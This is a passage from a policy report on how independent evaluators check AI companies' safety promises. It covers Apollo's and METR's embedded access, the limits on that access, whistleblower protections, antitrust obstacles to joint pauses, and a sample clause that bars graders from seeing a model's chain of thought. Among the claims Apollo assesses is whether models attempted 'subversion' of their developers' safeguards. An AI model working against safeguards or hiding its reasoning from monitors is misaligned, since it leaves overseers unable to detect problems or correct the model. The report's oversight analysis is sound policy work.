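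- Goodfire will use its tools for analysing the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's terms are public in the most detail. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning working against their developers' safeguards.
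2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The first three claims are that something did not happen, so they are as hard to prove as that a promise of restraint was kept. Apollo would have to search all internal use of the models to establish the third, but it can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, so a favourable report will cover only a sample. The first claim overlaps with OpenAI's promise about grading, and Apollo's access to training data and intervention records may be enough to find a breach of that promise.

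OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. When Apollo publishes its two reports, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms give Apollo's verdict some protection, but readers may still have to accept it without seeing the evidence.

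The rules on interviews are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to. Apollo can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a grader saw the model's reasoning in one training run. If Apollo had access to the grader's inputs, it could check them and publish what it found. If it didn't, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer said.

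An attestation would be better evidence than a press statement because it would be specific and OpenAI would be making it to people who can check some of the surrounding facts. A false attestation about catastrophic risk could also violate California's SB 53. A refusal to attest, like silence, is informative only if OpenAI normally attests when the statement is true.

| What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
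|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | Publishes without approval | Reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can have supporting evidence redacted |
| Several kinds of expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, on unequal terms | One of four organisations, each with its own scope |
| Narrow redactions | Categories set in advance, and METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect |
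| Access of a highly privileged employee | Roughly that of the risk assessment teams, without architecture | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| Candid talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff chosen by OpenAI, with limits on publication |

### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which includes her remarks, also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

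Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper on chains of thought, was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him and two other safety staff. He called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. He knows more than most critics about how OpenAI works with evaluators, but he is not a neutral witness because the company has just fired him.

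The METR agreement is also narrower than METR wanted. In October, METR proposed that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But METR will be free to decide what to look for within the chosen run.

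OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, not a failure to deliver, and says it expects to deepen the relationships. It says that assessors get "deep access" to some of the resources its researchers use, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Altman's pledge, as reported, had no deadline.

OpenAI linked the agreements to a different promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls only for independent assessments of a company's safety controls. thezvi noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI is doing what it said it would under the Accord, but it plainly isn't yet giving assessors "employee-like access", since they need permission to talk to staff and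 few employees do. OpenAI could still keep the pledge in a later phase, but if it never mentions the pledge again, it will have revised it without saying so.

### Why evaluators accept weak terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses the terms gets no access, and the developer can invite a less demanding one. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted access that falls well short of the letter's fifth condition.

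Evaluators also often have little time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than most auditors. It accepts no payment for this work and relies on donations from individuals, charities and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. The field is so small that it is hard to find an evaluator with the necessary skills and no such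 ties.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and the regulator can order the bank to change. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to invite back an evaluator whose report embarrassed the company.

### Audits that a company doesn't control

The White House Accord of 29 September doesn't change this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and President Trump has called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to four layers of control: technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Companies choose their own auditors because the Accord doesn't establish a common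 one, and it doesn't specify how to test (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides how its controls are intended to operate, so weak controls can pass if they work as planned. Still, if a company lists a promise not to do something among its controls, an auditor will check it, and the directors can't easily claim they never heard of a breach.

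Illinois will make outside audits compulsory from 2028. A developer there won't be able to end the audits because it disliked the last one, which removes much of the pressure on evaluators. But 2028 is two years away, a long time in this field, and a compulsory audit can still be weak if the developer picks the auditor and decides what the auditor sees.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. AB 1405 provides for a public registry where AI auditors enrol and people can report auditors' misconduct. A registry helps exclude dishonest auditors but doesn't give honest ones any access. An early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage.

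SB 813 thus offered a reward for inviting inspectors in, whereas most proposals rely on penalties. But certifying bodies might compete for customers by being lenient, and the public would then lose the right to sue and get little in return. Amodei opposes this kind of trade, arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

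The European Union already has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. An expert with the source code could find a loop in a model's design, which METR's team at Anthropic can't routinely do. But the Commission uses these powers to enforce the AI Act and investigate serious risks, so a broken promise matters to it only if the company's conduct also falls under the Act's rules or raises a serious risk.

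Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a fourth possibility, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, but it can fine them or expel them from the business because federal law requires most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Without such a law, a company could leave an AI industry body as soon as it failed a test.

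Elon Musk has suggested instead that companies, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the inspector can see | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR publishes it |
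| White House Accord | Each company | Not specified | Not specified | The company is expected to fix the problem |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The public | The model and its source code | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The body itself | Its members | Models before release | Fines or expulsion, if a law allows them |

Both companies say they would accept compulsory versions of what they now do voluntarily. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. In June Anthropic proposed a law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, these developers would have to hire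 an independent evaluator within six months, and a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model.

That last power matters as much as access. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to fix what they find. Embedded evaluators make it more likely that others detect a breach, but they do little to raise the penalty for it unless someone with power over the company acts on their reports.

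### Employees who report a breach

An employee can reveal a breach that no evaluator was looking for. Suppose, as in the earlier example of secret projects, that each person who knows of a breach has a 2% chance of exposing it. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 40%. A clearly worded promise in the earlier example held if the chance of detection was at least 36%, so legal protection could be enough to make such a promise hold. These numbers are invented, but protecting employees costs very little compared with monitoring data centres.

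Companies have sometimes made it financially risky for former employees to speak out. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

Under SB 53, frontier developers must now let certain employees report concerns, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. This applies when the employee reasonably believes that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel,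 send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their officers and directors of the reports at least quarterly.

These rules have three gaps that matter for informal promises.

These whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a misconfigured grader may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities.

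Breaking a promise isn't always illegal. A large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own published safety framework, so an employee can safely report a breach of a promise in that document. If an executive made the promise in an interview, the employee may not be legally protected for reporting a breach unless it creates a catastrophic danger.

SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or embedded evaluators. An OpenAI engineer who approached Apollo with a concern could not count on this protection, and Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing the concern properly. A simple amendment could add evaluators to the list. Until then, developers could promise in writing not to retaliate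 against anyone who talks to evaluators.

Employees have a financial reason to report a breach if the company has misled investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

### When holding back together looks like collusion

Most of the promises that would do the most good involve several companies, and American competition law makes these the hardest to write down. Felstead (2026) explains the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example.

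Suppose three developers signed a contract not to train any model below a log-perplexity of 0.70. Although meant for safety, the contract would take the form of an agreement between competitors not to make a better product. If a court treated it as a limit on output, the companies would lose the antitrust case without being able to argue that the limit made anybody safer.

They might lose under the rule of reason too. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. But even if a company's lawyers expect to win, they must consider years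 of litigation, damages of three times the harm, class actions and lawsuits by individual states.

The risk depends on how the companies coordinate. Felstead distinguishes three versions of a scheme in which a model that fails a safety test triggers a pause:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk, but nobody can count on the others.
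- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so a court might see an agreement between rivals behind the contracts.
- The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other. This is the most reliable version and the most dangerous legally.

A written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating would help make an agreement between companies work, but a prosecutor could also use them as evidence that the agreement exists. Companies that want to hold back together therefore have a reason to keep their understanding vague, oral or secret. The Sherman Act still covers unwritten agreements, and courts can infer them from conduct, but such agreements are harder to prove, both for a prosecutor and for anyone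 who later wants to hold a company to one.

This fear could explain why promises between AI companies are so hard to document. But it could equally have stopped companies from making any, so it isn't evidence that secret agreements exist.

Even a public offer to a competitor can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop competing on price. Valassis settled, although the rival had never accepted. Anthropic made a conditional offer to its competitors in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its reasons were very different from Valassis's, and a case against it seems unlikely, but a cautious lawyer would want such statements addressed to governments and the public.

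The White House's support doesn't settle whether the companies can legally coordinate. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had propped up prices. The companies that signed the Accord agreed to meet and establish common standards, and meetings about testing methods are fairly safe legally. But in September Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. No court appears to have ruled on a pause agreed between AI developers, so these judgments about legal risk remain informed opinion.

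### Ways around the problem

Felstead considers a law the cleanest remedy but the least likely one in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain threshold, or to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, each company would simply be obeying the law and would need no agreement with its rivals. Competitors can also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government.

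The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner. They have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could say when they would judge a pausing arrangement by the rule of reason. A group of companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Neither step would bind private plaintiffs or the states, so the companies would still face some legal risk.

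Until then, developers can agree to publish their log-perplexity scores on the same test text, which involves no promise to produce less. Each company could then set and announce its own limit. This is weaker than a contract because any company can withdraw, but the others would at least see it happen.

Felstead is right to oppose a general exemption for AI companies. If a few very large companies could lawfully agree on how fast to improve their products, they could use that permission to keep prices high and newcomers out. A narrow exemption could require them to publish the agreement, let an independent body verify it, and give it an end date. Those conditions would also make the promise much easier for outsiders to check.

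### A clause that outsiders could check

A company can write a better promise without anyone's permission. The clause below was written for this report as an illustration, and no company has adopted it. It would replace OpenAI's sentence "We avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL."

1. *Activity.* In reinforcement learning on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the Company will not let a grader or data filter receive the model's chain of thought. A limit on the length of the chain of thought is allowed if the Company has published it.
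2. *Measure.* A program will compare every input to a grader or filter with the chain of thought from the same attempt. An input counts as an exposure if it contains 20 or more consecutive tokens of the chain of thought that do not also appear in the task, the model's answer or its actions. The permitted number of exposures is zero.
3. *Records.* The Company will keep all these inputs, the chains of thought and the code that produced the inputs for three years. Every day it will send the Inspector a cryptographic commitment to the new records.
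4. *Inspector.* The Inspector will be a named organisation that takes no payment from the Company and does no other business with it. It may run the program, read any records it selects and interview any employee in private. It will publish its findings without the Company's approval, and the Company may redact only customer data and the content of training tasks.
5. *Notice of change.* The Company will announce any weakening of this clause 180 days before it takes effect. The old wording will continue to apply to training runs that have already begun.
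6. *Consequence.* The Company will publish any exposure within 15 days of finding it, and will not release the model until the Inspector has reported on the likely effect or 60 days have passed. If the Inspector finds an exposure that the Company knew about and did not publish, the Company will repeat the affected training before release.

The measure would have caught OpenAI's and Anthropic's errors if the graders received the reasoning word for word. It would miss a grader that received only a summary of the reasoning, so the Inspector should also read some inputs from every type of training task. The clause doesn't cover training a new model to imitate an older one's transcripts, which would need a separate promise.

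The sixth item treats a company that reports its own mistake much more leniently than one that conceals it, because otherwise companies would be safest if they chose not to look for mistakes. The 60-day maximum prevents a slow Inspector from holding up a release indefinitely, but it also lets a company that has exposed a lot of reasoning wait out the 60 days. A stricter version could set a level of exposure above which the company must repeat the training.

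A large developer could put the clause in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. Breaking the clause would then be unlawful, and the law would protect employees who reported it. SB 53 allows a developer to publish changes to its framework up to 30 days after making them, so the 180 days' notice would go beyond what the law requires.
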